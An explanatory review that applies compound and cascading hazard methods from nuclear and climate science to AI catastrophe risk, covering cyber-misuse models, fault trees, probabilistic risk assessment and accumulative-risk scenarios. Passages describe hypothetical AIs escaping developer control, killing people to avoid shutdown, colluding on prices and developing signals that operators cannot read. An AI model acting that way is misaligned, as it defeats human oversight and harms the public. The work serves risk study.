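# Using compound and cascading hazard methods to model AI catastrophes with many causes

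## Basic ideas: hazards, threat models, and compound and cascading events

Compound and cascading hazard methods are techniques for studying disasters with more than one cause. Disaster scientists use them where studying each hazard separately would give a poor picture of the damage, as when an earthquake sets off a tsunami, or a forest fire strips a slope of vegetation and heavy rain later turns it into a debris flow. AI may call for similar methods, though most analysis of AI risk still considers one danger at a time. AI systems increasingly work inside the organisations that keep a society running, and a catastrophe could grow out of many smaller failures among them (an accumulative scenario) rather than one abrupt act by one very capable system (a decisive scenario).

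### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A flood in an empty valley is not a disaster, so disaster scientists split risk into parts. *Handbook of Multi-hazard, Multi-Risk Definitions and Concepts* (Gill, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) collects the United Nations' standard definitions of these parts. A hazard is a process or event that can cause harm, such as a flood. Exposure means the people, systems and assets that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability means the conditions that make them more likely to suffer harm, such as weak walls or poverty. The UN also includes capacity, the skills and resources a society uses to cope. Disaster risk is the loss that could occur in a given period, expressed as a probability that depends on all four.

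A common shorthand is a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

This gives zero risk for the empty valley, where exposure is zero. It works less well when the terms affect one another. For example, a first flood can weaken houses and empty the relief fund, so that a second flood of the same size does more damage. Gill and colleagues therefore also present risk as a general function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and time, with links between the terms. In one of their examples, putting a house on stilts makes it less vulnerable to floods but more vulnerable to earthquakes. An engineer who studies only floods might therefore recommend stilts in a place where they could make an earthquake more deadly.

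These definitions also cover man-made events. The UN counts human activity as a possible hazard and lists infrastructure failures among technological hazards, so a faulty AI update fits its definition.

### Threat models

People who work on AI risk more often start from a threat model, a term they share with computer security. A threat model describes how one kind of danger leads to harm, including the source, the steps and the outcome. For example, a criminal group with access to a capable AI model (the source) might use it to find a flaw in banking software, break in and corrupt the account records (the steps), forcing the bank to stop all payments (the outcome). In a different threat model, the source might be an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, which pursues a goal that its operators never intended.

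A threat model follows one danger forward to its result, whereas a disaster study usually starts with a place and covers the hazards that could hit it. A threat model can therefore describe the hazard in great detail but include little about exposure and vulnerability, such as how many banks run the same software or whether shops can take cash for a week.

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. A country has a payments network, an emergency communications network and a power grid run from a control desk. All three rely on agents built on the same AI model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a severe AI-related failure.

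An analyst could write a good threat model for each of the three networks and put each one's chance of failure at 1%. A disaster scientist would also ask how a power outage would affect emergency calls, and whether whatever made the grid's agents fail is likely to make the other networks' agents fail too.

### Three reasons why failures occur together

Suppose the power grid and the payments network fail on the same afternoon. One failure may have caused the other, something else may have caused both, or the two may be unrelated. Nuclear engineers distinguish these cases because they have to plan for several things going wrong at a reactor at once. *Compound and Cascading Hazards*, a reference page from EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, calls the first case consequential, the second correlated and the third coincidental.

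In consequential hazards, one event triggers another. The example contains a cascading event of this kind, in which the grid's agents make a bad switching decision, the power goes off, and the payments network stops when its backup batteries run down. Such links often have a threshold. *Guidance Document Issue TU* (2020), from the western European nuclear regulators' association WENRA, notes that an earthquake causes landslides only above a certain magnitude and within a certain distance. Similarly, a ten-minute power cut may have no effect on a payments network that a two-day cut would stop.

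Correlated hazards share a common cause but do not cause each other. WENRA's example is a cold front that brings high wind, lightning, heavy rain and hail. The front need not be a hazard itself. Similarly, a routine AI model update might look harmless but still introduce the same faulty behavior in the grid's agents and the payment agents.

Coincidental hazards are unrelated but overlap in time. For example, the grid's agents might misjudge demand in the same week that a separate fault in the payments network's own software stops transfers. Duration matters a good deal, because a failure that lasts a month is far more likely to overlap with another than one that lasts an hour.

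In ordinary statistics, "correlated" covers any two things that tend to occur together, including cases where one causes the other, but in nuclear safety it covers only those with a common cause. Engineers also disagree on some classifications. WENRA lists earthquake and landslide as a case of one hazard causing another. *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) puts ground shaking and landslide under common cause, which it calls "associated". They probably differ because WENRA starts with the shaking, which causes the landslide, while the paper starts with the earthquake, which causes both.

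### The Fukushima accident

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how much that choice matters. On 11 March 2011, the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck off the coast. According to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), the three reactors then running shut down automatically, as designed. The shaking brought down a transmission tower and badly damaged a substation, which cut off the plant's outside power. Emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and cooling continued. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake. It flooded generators, electrical panels and batteries, and within five minutes five of the plant's six units had lost alternating-current power. Operators wired scavenged car batteries to their instruments. According to the International Atomic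 Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the fuel in three reactors melted and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Choi and colleagues class an earthquake and its tsunami as consequential. That is plainly right for the two hazards, but not for the plant's power supplies. The diesel generators were there to take over if the outside line failed, and the line's failure did not damage them. Both failed because of a single earthquake, whose shaking cut the line and whose tsunami flooded the generators. The accident is therefore a cascade if the boxes in the diagram represent hazards, and a common-cause failure if they represent power supplies. Anyone who draws such a diagram for AI will also have to choose what the boxes represent.

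Differences in vulnerability explain much of why some units fared better than others. The reactors withstood the shaking well, but the room with the diesel generators for Units 1, 2 and 3 was closer to sea level than at other Japanese plants, according to IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*. Backups are most useful when they don't share the weaknesses of the systems they back up. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood. It kept Unit 6 powered and later powered Unit 5 too, through a cable link that workers finished at five the next morning.

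The earthquake and tsunami also hampered the emergency response. Wrecked roads and traffic jams kept the emergency centre, about 5 km from the plant, from ever being fully staffed, and it lost every communications circuit except a satellite link. Rising radiation then forced the staff to evacuate. The IAEA found that planners had not considered a crisis at several reactors at once and had not prepared enough for a nuclear accident during a natural disaster.

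*Multi-hazard risk assessment and management* (Tiggeloven, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) opens its review of the field with this disaster as an example of a cascade. It was a cascade, but it is weaker evidence for multi-hazard methods than it first appears. The sea walls were too low, and a better study of the tsunami alone, followed by building higher walls or placing the generators higher up, might have prevented most of the harm at the plant. Such a study would still have missed the crisis at several reactors at once, with blocked roads and dead phone lines outside.

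### Four types of compound event

Climate scientists use a broader term, "compound event", for a combination of drivers or hazards that together produce harm, whether or not one causes another. A driver is whatever produces the hazard, such as a weather system that brings rain. Jakob Zscheischler and colleagues sorted these events into four types in a 2020 review, *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events*. The weather examples below come from a set of slides on the same scheme by Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, *A typology of compound climate and weather events*. The AI counterparts are this report's own illustrative analogies.

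In a preconditioned event, an earlier condition makes a hazard do more damage. The spring of 2010 was unusually warm in the northeastern United States, and trees put out their leaves early. The warmth itself was harmless, but it left the new leaves exposed when frost came between 9 and 11 May. Some sugar maples lost all their leaves, while nearby beeches and birches kept growing. An AI counterpart would be a grid company whose AI agents perform so well for five years that it lays off its human operators. A fault that those operators would have fixed in an hour then blacks out a city.

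A multivariate event combines several drivers or hazards in one impact. The standard example is coastal flooding, in which one low-pressure system drops heavy rain on two river catchments and pushes a storm surge against the coast, so the rivers swell while the sea is high. In a hypothetical AI example, a newly released model is better at both finding software flaws and writing persuasive messages. Criminals use it to attack a bank's systems on the same day that others use it to spread rumours that the bank is failing. Together, the two attacks overwhelm the bank, which could have handled either one alone.

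A temporally compounding event is a succession of hazards in the same place. Analysts can easily overlook one. For example, one common index counts a heatwave only after at least six hot days in a row. Baldwin and colleagues pointed out in a 2019 study that the 1995 Chicago heatwave, one of the deadliest in the United States since 1980, had five. In other deadly heatwaves, cooler days interrupted the run of hot days, though people may have been more vulnerable when the heat returned. In an AI counterpart, a payments network has a series of short outages, and staff are still correcting accounts from one when the next begins. The official record omits them all because each is too brief to reach the regulator's reporting threshold.

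Spatially compounding events strike several connected places, and the harm comes from their combined impact. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can bring drought to South Africa and northeastern Brazil and both drought and heat to North America, so that maize fails in all three. Each country might cope with a poor harvest by importing maize, but only if the harvest is good somewhere else. A comparable AI event would be a faulty model update that disables hospital scheduling in several neighbouring countries at once, when each had planned to send its patients across the border. Researchers can use data to check for such links between crop failures. Bevacqua, De Michele and colleagues (2021), in *Guidelines for studying diverse types of compound weather and climate events*, found that crop failures in France and Germany are strongly correlated.

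The 2020 review acknowledges that the types overlap. A bad update that hits the power grid, the payments network and the emergency network could count as multivariate or as spatially compounding, depending on whether one treats the affected country as a single location or as many separate sites. The typology also can't replace the nuclear terms, because it describes how the parts of an event are related in time and space but not whether one part caused another.

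### When an interaction matters

Some interactions between hazards lower risk. Tiggeloven and colleagues state that single-hazard approaches systematically underestimate risk when hazards interact, which is therefore too strong as a general rule. Choi and colleagues allow for pairs of hazards that physically exclude each other, and an outage that takes an AI agent offline also stops that agent from spreading its errors. WENRA considers it unreasonable to plan for two rare, unrelated hazards happening at once. It makes an exception for frequent events such as spring tides, which don't threaten a plant by themselves but occur so often that one will eventually coincide with a severe storm.

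Leaving out combinations of hazards can also be dangerous. Choi and colleagues give the example of a chemical spill on a road near a nuclear plant. The spill may be too minor to analyse on its own, but after an earthquake it could keep operators from doing their work and block access to the site. An analyst who rules out minor hazards one by one would drop the spill before considering it together with an earthquake.

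Yet nobody can study every combination. Choi and colleagues first screened a standard list of hazards one at a time, keeping those that might matter only in combination. That left 25 hazards, which make 300 possible pairs and 2,300 sets of three. They merged the hazards into 16 groups, which still leaves 120 pairs. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that countries that modelled combined hazards at nuclear plants needed no new modelling methods, though the number of accident sequences was sometimes hard to manage. They also report that how to combine the risk from linked hazards with the risk from the same hazards taken singly remains unsolved. Reactors are among the most closely studied machines in the world, so AI analysts should not expect modelling combined hazards to be easy.

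In the invented example, all three networks would fail in the same year about once in a million years if they failed independently, but as often as once a century if one shared fault caused every failure. This difference doesn't change the average yearly damage if losing all three networks together does only as much damage as the three separate losses combined. The link matters if the joint loss does much more damage than that, as it would if people could not heat their homes, buy food or call an ambulance.

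It can also change what the operators should do. Suppose the emergency network could switch to a different AI model that is no more reliable than the present one. If the failures are unrelated, switching doesn't help, because the network still has a 1% chance of failure. If they come from faults in the shared model, switching may keep the ambulances running when the power fails. An arrow on the diagram showing that a long payments failure would eventually delay the grid's supplier invoices could be accurate without changing the estimate or the choice. The question for AI risk is which interactions change an estimate or a decision and which only complicate the diagram.

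## Modelling AI catastrophes one threat at a time

Analysts who quantify AI risk usually use single-threat analysis, which estimates the risk of each threat separately and either leaves out interactions or adds them at the end. The best work of this kind is careful and detailed, so compound and cascading hazard methods are worth using only if they add something to it.

### A model of AI-assisted cyber attacks

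*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the fullest examples, estimates how much AI could add to the yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each kind is defined by its attacker, target and method. Attackers range from hobbyists with a budget of up to $1,000 to the most capable states. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. In one scenario, an amateur breaks into a company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. In another, a ransomware gang attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. In a third, state-backed hackers cut the power to several US counties.

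The team calculated the expected loss in each scenario from four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As a made-up example, if 20 gangs each made 50 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeeded, and each success did $1 million of damage, the total damage would be $100 million a year.

To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into steps. They took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining a first foothold or moving from one machine to the next. An attack succeeds only if every step does:

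P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The word "given" matters because an intruder who is good enough to break in is probably also better than average at moving around inside. Small improvements at each step also compound. Suppose the gangs' 10% comes from three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%. If AI raises each by ten percentage points, the overall chance becomes 18% and the yearly loss rises to $180 million, even if the number of gangs and attempts stays the same.

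The researchers then estimated a baseline, the losses if AI gave attackers no real help. They used police, government and industry figures, mostly from the previous two or three years, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

To link the baseline to AI progress, they used scores on two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by the fastest human team's solving time. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), which several of the attacks depend on.

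No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the team asked experts. Of the 43 they approached, nine agreed to take part. Each expert answered questions such as how likely a given step would be to succeed if attackers had an AI model able to solve a certain puzzle. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

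Human experts made estimates only for the ransomware attack on smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the only one where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, which is a serious weakness in the other eight models.

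### Bayesian networks and simulated losses

The team combined these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain. An arrow from one box to another means that the second box's probabilities depend on the first, and the arrows never form a loop.

A small Bayesian network for the invented country could have a box for "faulty model update", with arrows to "grid fails" and "payments fail". Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a faulty update has a 1% chance of happening each year and gives the grid and the payment system each a separate 50% chance of failing. Unrelated faults make up the rest of each system's 1% yearly risk of failure. Both systems would then fail in the same year about once in 400 years, compared with once in 10,000 years if their failures were independent. A Bayesian network can therefore represent a common cause, but only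 if the modeller includes it.

In the cyber model, the boxes at the top are the benchmark scores. Arrows run from them to the attack steps, the number of attackers and the other factors, so a higher score can raise several factors at once. A computer draws a value for each box from the top down, works out the yearly loss and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses a single expert's estimates, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a run would hide this.

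Murray and colleagues ran the network at two levels of AI capability. One matched the best public results as of October 2025, and the other assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. At the higher level, losses rose much further. AI has advanced quickly since October 2025, so the higher level may now be the better guide. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

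The seven-out-of-nine result is less impressive than it sounds because the team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, are also doubtful. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might hinder attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off some of the very high losses and lowered the average. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

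Even so, the model has strengths. Someone who disagrees with it can point to a particular step and propose a different number. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If losses stay flat, reviewers can look for the mistake. It would be much harder to find a mistake if an analyst had predicted only that AI would make cybercrime "significantly" worse.

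### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it, whereas a Bayesian network can start from causes and work towards a loss. The tree joins failures with AND gates, which require all the failures below them to happen, and OR gates, which require at least one.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used this technique for an early model of AI catastrophe, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016). The model describes a decisive scenario, in which the outcome at the top is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI that has become far more intelligent than humans by repeatedly improving itself. A simple tree of this kind might have an AND gate under the catastrophe, so that it happens only if an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes its developers' control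 and acts in ways that harm people. Preventing any one of the three would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum also marked where people could intervene, and offered the model as a foundation for later numerical work.

Fault trees also go wrong most easily at their AND gates. Suppose that in the invented country, the emergency network loses power only if the grid fails and the network's own backup generator fails to start. If the grid has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the generator has a 5% chance of not starting, multiplying the two gives 0.05%, or once in 2,000 years. But if the generator's controls use the same AI model as the grid, and whatever makes the grid's agents fail also stops the generator, the chance is 1%, or 20 times higher. Fukushima's diesel generators failed in a similar way. Engineers can fix such a tree by adding the shared fault as a separate event, but only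 if they know about it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers use fault trees as part of probabilistic risk assessment, a general method for estimating how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for assessing a single AI system. Assessors go through a long list of the system's features, such as its ability to plan, its knowledge of biology and its access to tools, and ask what harm each could lead to. They trace pathways forward from the feature to the harm, and backward from the harm using techniques such as fault trees.

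They then place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands run from about one in ten or higher to less than one in a trillion. Wide bands suit this field because there are too few past accidents to support a precise figure like 3.7%.

The framework also has a list of "propagation operators", which describe ways in which a harm can spread or grow. Several are close to ideas from disaster science:

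| Operator | Meaning | Illustration from the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up to a large one over time | Repeated payment errors drain the savings of small shops |
| Correlation | Many users or copies of a system make related decisions, causing harm that tests of a single copy would miss | Grid and payment agents misread the same data on the same day |
| Accrual | An event that is unlikely in any one year becomes likely over many years | A 1% yearly chance of failure becomes about 18% over 20 years |
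| Compounding | A harm appears only when something else also goes wrong | A slow emergency network matters only during a blackout |

An operator is mainly a prompt for thinking of new scenarios, despite its mathematical name. An assessor looking at a bad switching decision on the power grid could apply "correlation" and write a scenario in which the payment agents go wrong too. The assessor must then estimate how likely that is. Wisakanto and colleagues allow for simulations where good ones exist, but expect most estimates about society to rest on structured expert judgement. The operators are optional, so a quick assessment may not use them.

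The workbook's summary of results can also understate the combined risk of several scenarios. For each group of features, the report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario, so that averaging does not hide a severe risk. This is sensible if the main worry is one terrible event. But twenty moderate scenarios can get the same headline score as one, even if together they would overwhelm a country. A separate table counts the scenarios but does not show which are likely to happen together. An assessor can work around this by writing the combination as its own scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the larger gap and call for better ways to model correlated failures across several AI systems.

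### Separate pathways for six risks

A pathway model can be useful without any probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of an example scenario. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a dangerous agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

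Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional, whether it involves one AI agent or several, and whether its causes form a simple chain or a web with feedback. These dimensions can describe complex disasters. For example, Chin notes that a small disruption in a tightly run global supply chain could set off disproportionately large failures.

Chin's classification of weapons of mass destruction as a linear, first-order risk is harder to accept. Chin describes the effects as mostly confined to those directly involved. That may fit a small chemical attack, but a contagious pathogen would spread far beyond the attacker and the first victims, and hospitals would lose staff just as patient numbers rose. The chain looks simple partly because it stops at the first wave of deaths. Drawing one flowchart per risk also makes it awkward to show how one risk contributes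 to another, as when an international crisis gives a government a reason to launch a cyber attack.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies also divide the problem by type of threat. According to Murray and colleagues' 2025 methodology paper, the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify the safeguards a company must apply if tests show that a model has reached each threshold. Chin writes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas on which companies broadly agree: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber attacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

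Modelling one threat at a time is practical because a company can give each threat area its own team, tests and safeguards, and outsiders can check whether the company did what it promised. An instruction to prevent all bad combinations of events would be too broad for a company to act on.

But a capability threshold is different from a limit on risk. US aviation rules limit risk by requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. An AI capability threshold is not based on such a rate. It measures the hazard and mostly leaves out exposure, so a model could stay below the threshold while the number of power grids relying on it grew from one to fifty.

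Several models could also exceed a threshold together when none does so alone. Reviewers of the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues raised a similar concern about combining models that each seem harmless. Suppose a bank attack has two steps, tricking an employee and then exploiting a software flaw, and a company's threshold is a 50% chance of completing both. Model A succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Model B's success rates are the reverse. Each model alone has a 9% chance of completing the attack, well below the threshold, but a criminal who uses A for the first step and B for the second has an 81% chance.

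These numbers are invented, and real models might not work together this well. Criminals may also have little need to combine models if one is best at everything. But the objection is hard for a single company to answer, because it tests its own models, while criminals can also use those of other developers.

The cyber model allows for such mixing. Its 2025 level of AI capability combined Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on Cybench with an OpenAI coding agent's result on BountyBench, so the hypothetical attacker had the strengths of two companies' products.

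### Dependence within a threat and between threats

Single-threat analysis accounts for some dependence. Murray and colleagues make the chance of each attack step depend on the step before and let one benchmark score affect many factors. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to examine how pairs of features interact in their deeper assessments. But most of this dependence is within one threat or one AI system, and the links between threats get much less attention.

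One of the nine cyber scenarios shows why such links are hard to leave out. Criminals known as initial access brokers steal passwords and sell them. Most of the harm comes after the sale, when a buyer such as a ransomware gang uses the passwords. The researchers modelled the theft in detail but only roughly estimated the damage from the ransomware. They suggest that future work could chain the two models, using the output of one as an input to the other.

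The power grid scenario has a similar problem, this time in how it models damage. The researchers' description of the attack mentions knock-on effects on hospitals, telecoms and factories, but the model has only one factor for the damage per successful attack, so a single dollar figure has to cover them all. An expert might estimate the cost of a normal blackout quite well and still be far off if the emergency network happened to be down that week.

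The simulated losses also describe uncertainty about the average year, not the chance of a year of extreme losses. Adding the averages for all nine scenarios would give a valid average total even if the attacks were linked, but it would not show how often several happen at once. Murray and colleagues recognise that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losses above a certain amount.

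Murray and colleagues designed their methodology for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They do not claim that it works for more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

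## AI scenarios made of many smaller failures

Several researchers have described how diffuse AI risks could build up into a catastrophe. Most of these accounts are stories or arguments rather than models. To apply disaster methods to them, a modeler must first specify what fails, how the failures spread and why nobody repairs the damage in time.

### Decisive and accumulative scenarios

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In a decisive scenario, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off. In an accumulative scenario, AI causes a long series of smaller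 disruptions, none of them catastrophic alone. Each leaves society less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where many individually minor emissions add up to serious harm.

In the invented country, a decisive scenario might be one AI seizing all three networks in an afternoon. In an accumulative scenario, years of payment errors, false alarms and short outages use up the repair budget and lead people to ignore official messages. A winter storm no bigger than earlier ones then brings down the grid, and the country can no longer cope because it has become more vulnerable. Climate scientists would call this a preconditioned event.

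To explain how this could happen, Kasirzadeh borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts behave together. First, a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model, starts the process. Its effects then spread through a network, for example when a trading error triggers automatic responses from other trading programs. Next, the effects compound or cascade, as failing parts overload others or one AI's wrong output becomes another's input and the error grows. Finally, the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

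These stages alone do not distinguish the two kinds of scenario, since a superintelligence could also start a cascade. A blackout that spreads across a continent in an hour is also a cascade, but it involves no accumulated damage. Scenarios made of many smaller failures are distinguished by the claim that society loses some of its ability to recover between one disruption and the next. Both kinds of scenario could be real dangers, and a capable enough AI might cause a catastrophe without any earlier loss of that ability.

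### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

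Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. Riots break out, and order returns slowly because people no longer trust what they hear and are hard to organise. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to work together, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

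This is a thought experiment, so not every step needs evidence, but a modeller has to know which steps have some support.

| Link in the scenario | Status | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| A local power failure spreads through the grid | Argued | Research on power grids and on networks that depend on each other |
| Automated trading magnifies a small error | Argued | Research on automated markets |
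| Surveillance makes people censor themselves | Argued | Studies of how people behave when they think someone is watching |
| Blackouts bring down financial markets | Asserted | None for the size of the effect |
| Distrust slows the return of order | Asserted | None specific to emergencies |
| Crises at home turn regional conflicts into wars | Asserted | None |
| The damage is permanent | Mostly asserted | A general argument that the modern world is tightly connected |

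The early links in the scenario's causal chain are the best supported. Support weakens towards the end of the chain, where temporary harm escalates into the end of civilisation.

The trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is also a problem. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but this attack is large and might be catastrophic even in a healthy society. To show that the earlier decades of erosion matter, someone would have to compare the same attack with and without them. Some of the build-up, such as the new pathogens, also plays no part in the final collapse.

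### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also suffer a catastrophe without any disaster to trigger it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need human work to run, which AI could change.

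Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and labour's share of US output had stayed near 60% for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose out to companies that don't. Wages then shrink, and people have less influence as customers. Culture has also had a crude safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities, but ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other would not need healthy human communities to survive.

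States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, so they can give their citizens less attention. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need its citizens even less.

A remedy in one of these systems can weaken another, so they may not correct one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages. But citizens now rely on the state for income, and because the state no longer depends on them, they have less leverage if it later cuts the payments. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money to shape laws and public opinion.

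Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each system follows its instructions correctly.

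Methods that start from a list of hazards can miss a loss of human influence. The invented country's three networks could run without a fault for twenty years while its people lost all real influence over them, and an analyst who counted only outages would not detect the loss.

Chin's pathway model conflates the two ideas. It defines gradual loss of control as a series of small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers catastrophe, but its flowchart follows gradual disempowerment, which needs no such event. The difference affects which measures would help. Backup generators could help a weakened society survive a shock, but they would not give citizens back their bargaining power. Chin does identify one difficulty specific to this risk, which is that the hazard is hard to stop at the source because it is a useful, capable AI that people want.

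### Resistance and other forces that limit the damage

People might resist these changes. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds and under different laws, so a loss of influence in one country need not become global.

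The criticism is partly right, since neither account includes much about strikes, elections or revolts that succeed. But Jedlička overstates the case by saying that they contain only harmful feedback. Kasirzadeh's sketch of an accumulative catastrophe includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss how the state might restrain the market before explaining why they expect this to fail. They also argue that AI-assisted policing could stop protests before they had any effect.

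Resistance does not always make society safer, either. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that conflict over AI could itself be a major source of disruption. His example of a bank run shows how expectations alone can do damage. A sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the invented country, a rumour about the payment agents could start bank runs before any agent made a mistake.

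### Interacting agents in a power grid and a welfare system

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, offer more detailed scenarios in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They study harm that arises from the way AI agents interact, even when each agent does its own job well.

Their first scenario is a power grid in which agents trade electricity, forecast demand and manage the flow of power. A sunny forecast might lead several trading agents to buy at once. The price rises, other agents buy because it is rising, and the news attracts still more buyers until the bubble bursts. Agents might also learn to keep prices high. If one raises its price and its rival finds it profitable to match, both can overcharge without any agreement between their owners. Adding agents that bet against the trend can calm the market, but adding agents that fake trends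 can make prices swing unpredictably.

AI agents that learn to cooperate in running a power grid can develop their own signals, which are efficient but unreadable to people. Operators then struggle to tell a normal message from a fault or an attack. If false signals get in, the agents may stop coordinating, and overloads could spread through the grid and cause a blackout that cuts power to hospitals and transport.

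Some parts of this chain have happened or appeared in simulations. Paudel and Das simulated competing AI-run charging companies for electric cars and found moderate collusion. In Italy's 2003 blackout, failures in the power and communications networks made each other worse. A cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 cut power to about 225,000 households. But these examples come from different systems, and none contains the whole chain. High electricity prices can hurt people badly without causing a blackout, so the market scenarios are not evidence that one would occur.

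The second scenario begins with one person's application for welfare. The agent that checks it isn't allowed to use ethnicity, but it uses the applicant's postcode, which can reveal much the same thing, and labels the person "high risk". Agents at other agencies receive the label without the reasons and treat it as a fact. These agents use similar data and models, so they tend to agree, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Extra checks on people with the label find more errors, which makes the label seem correct. Some people give up applying. The system counts the drop in applications as a drop in need, and the budget shrinks.

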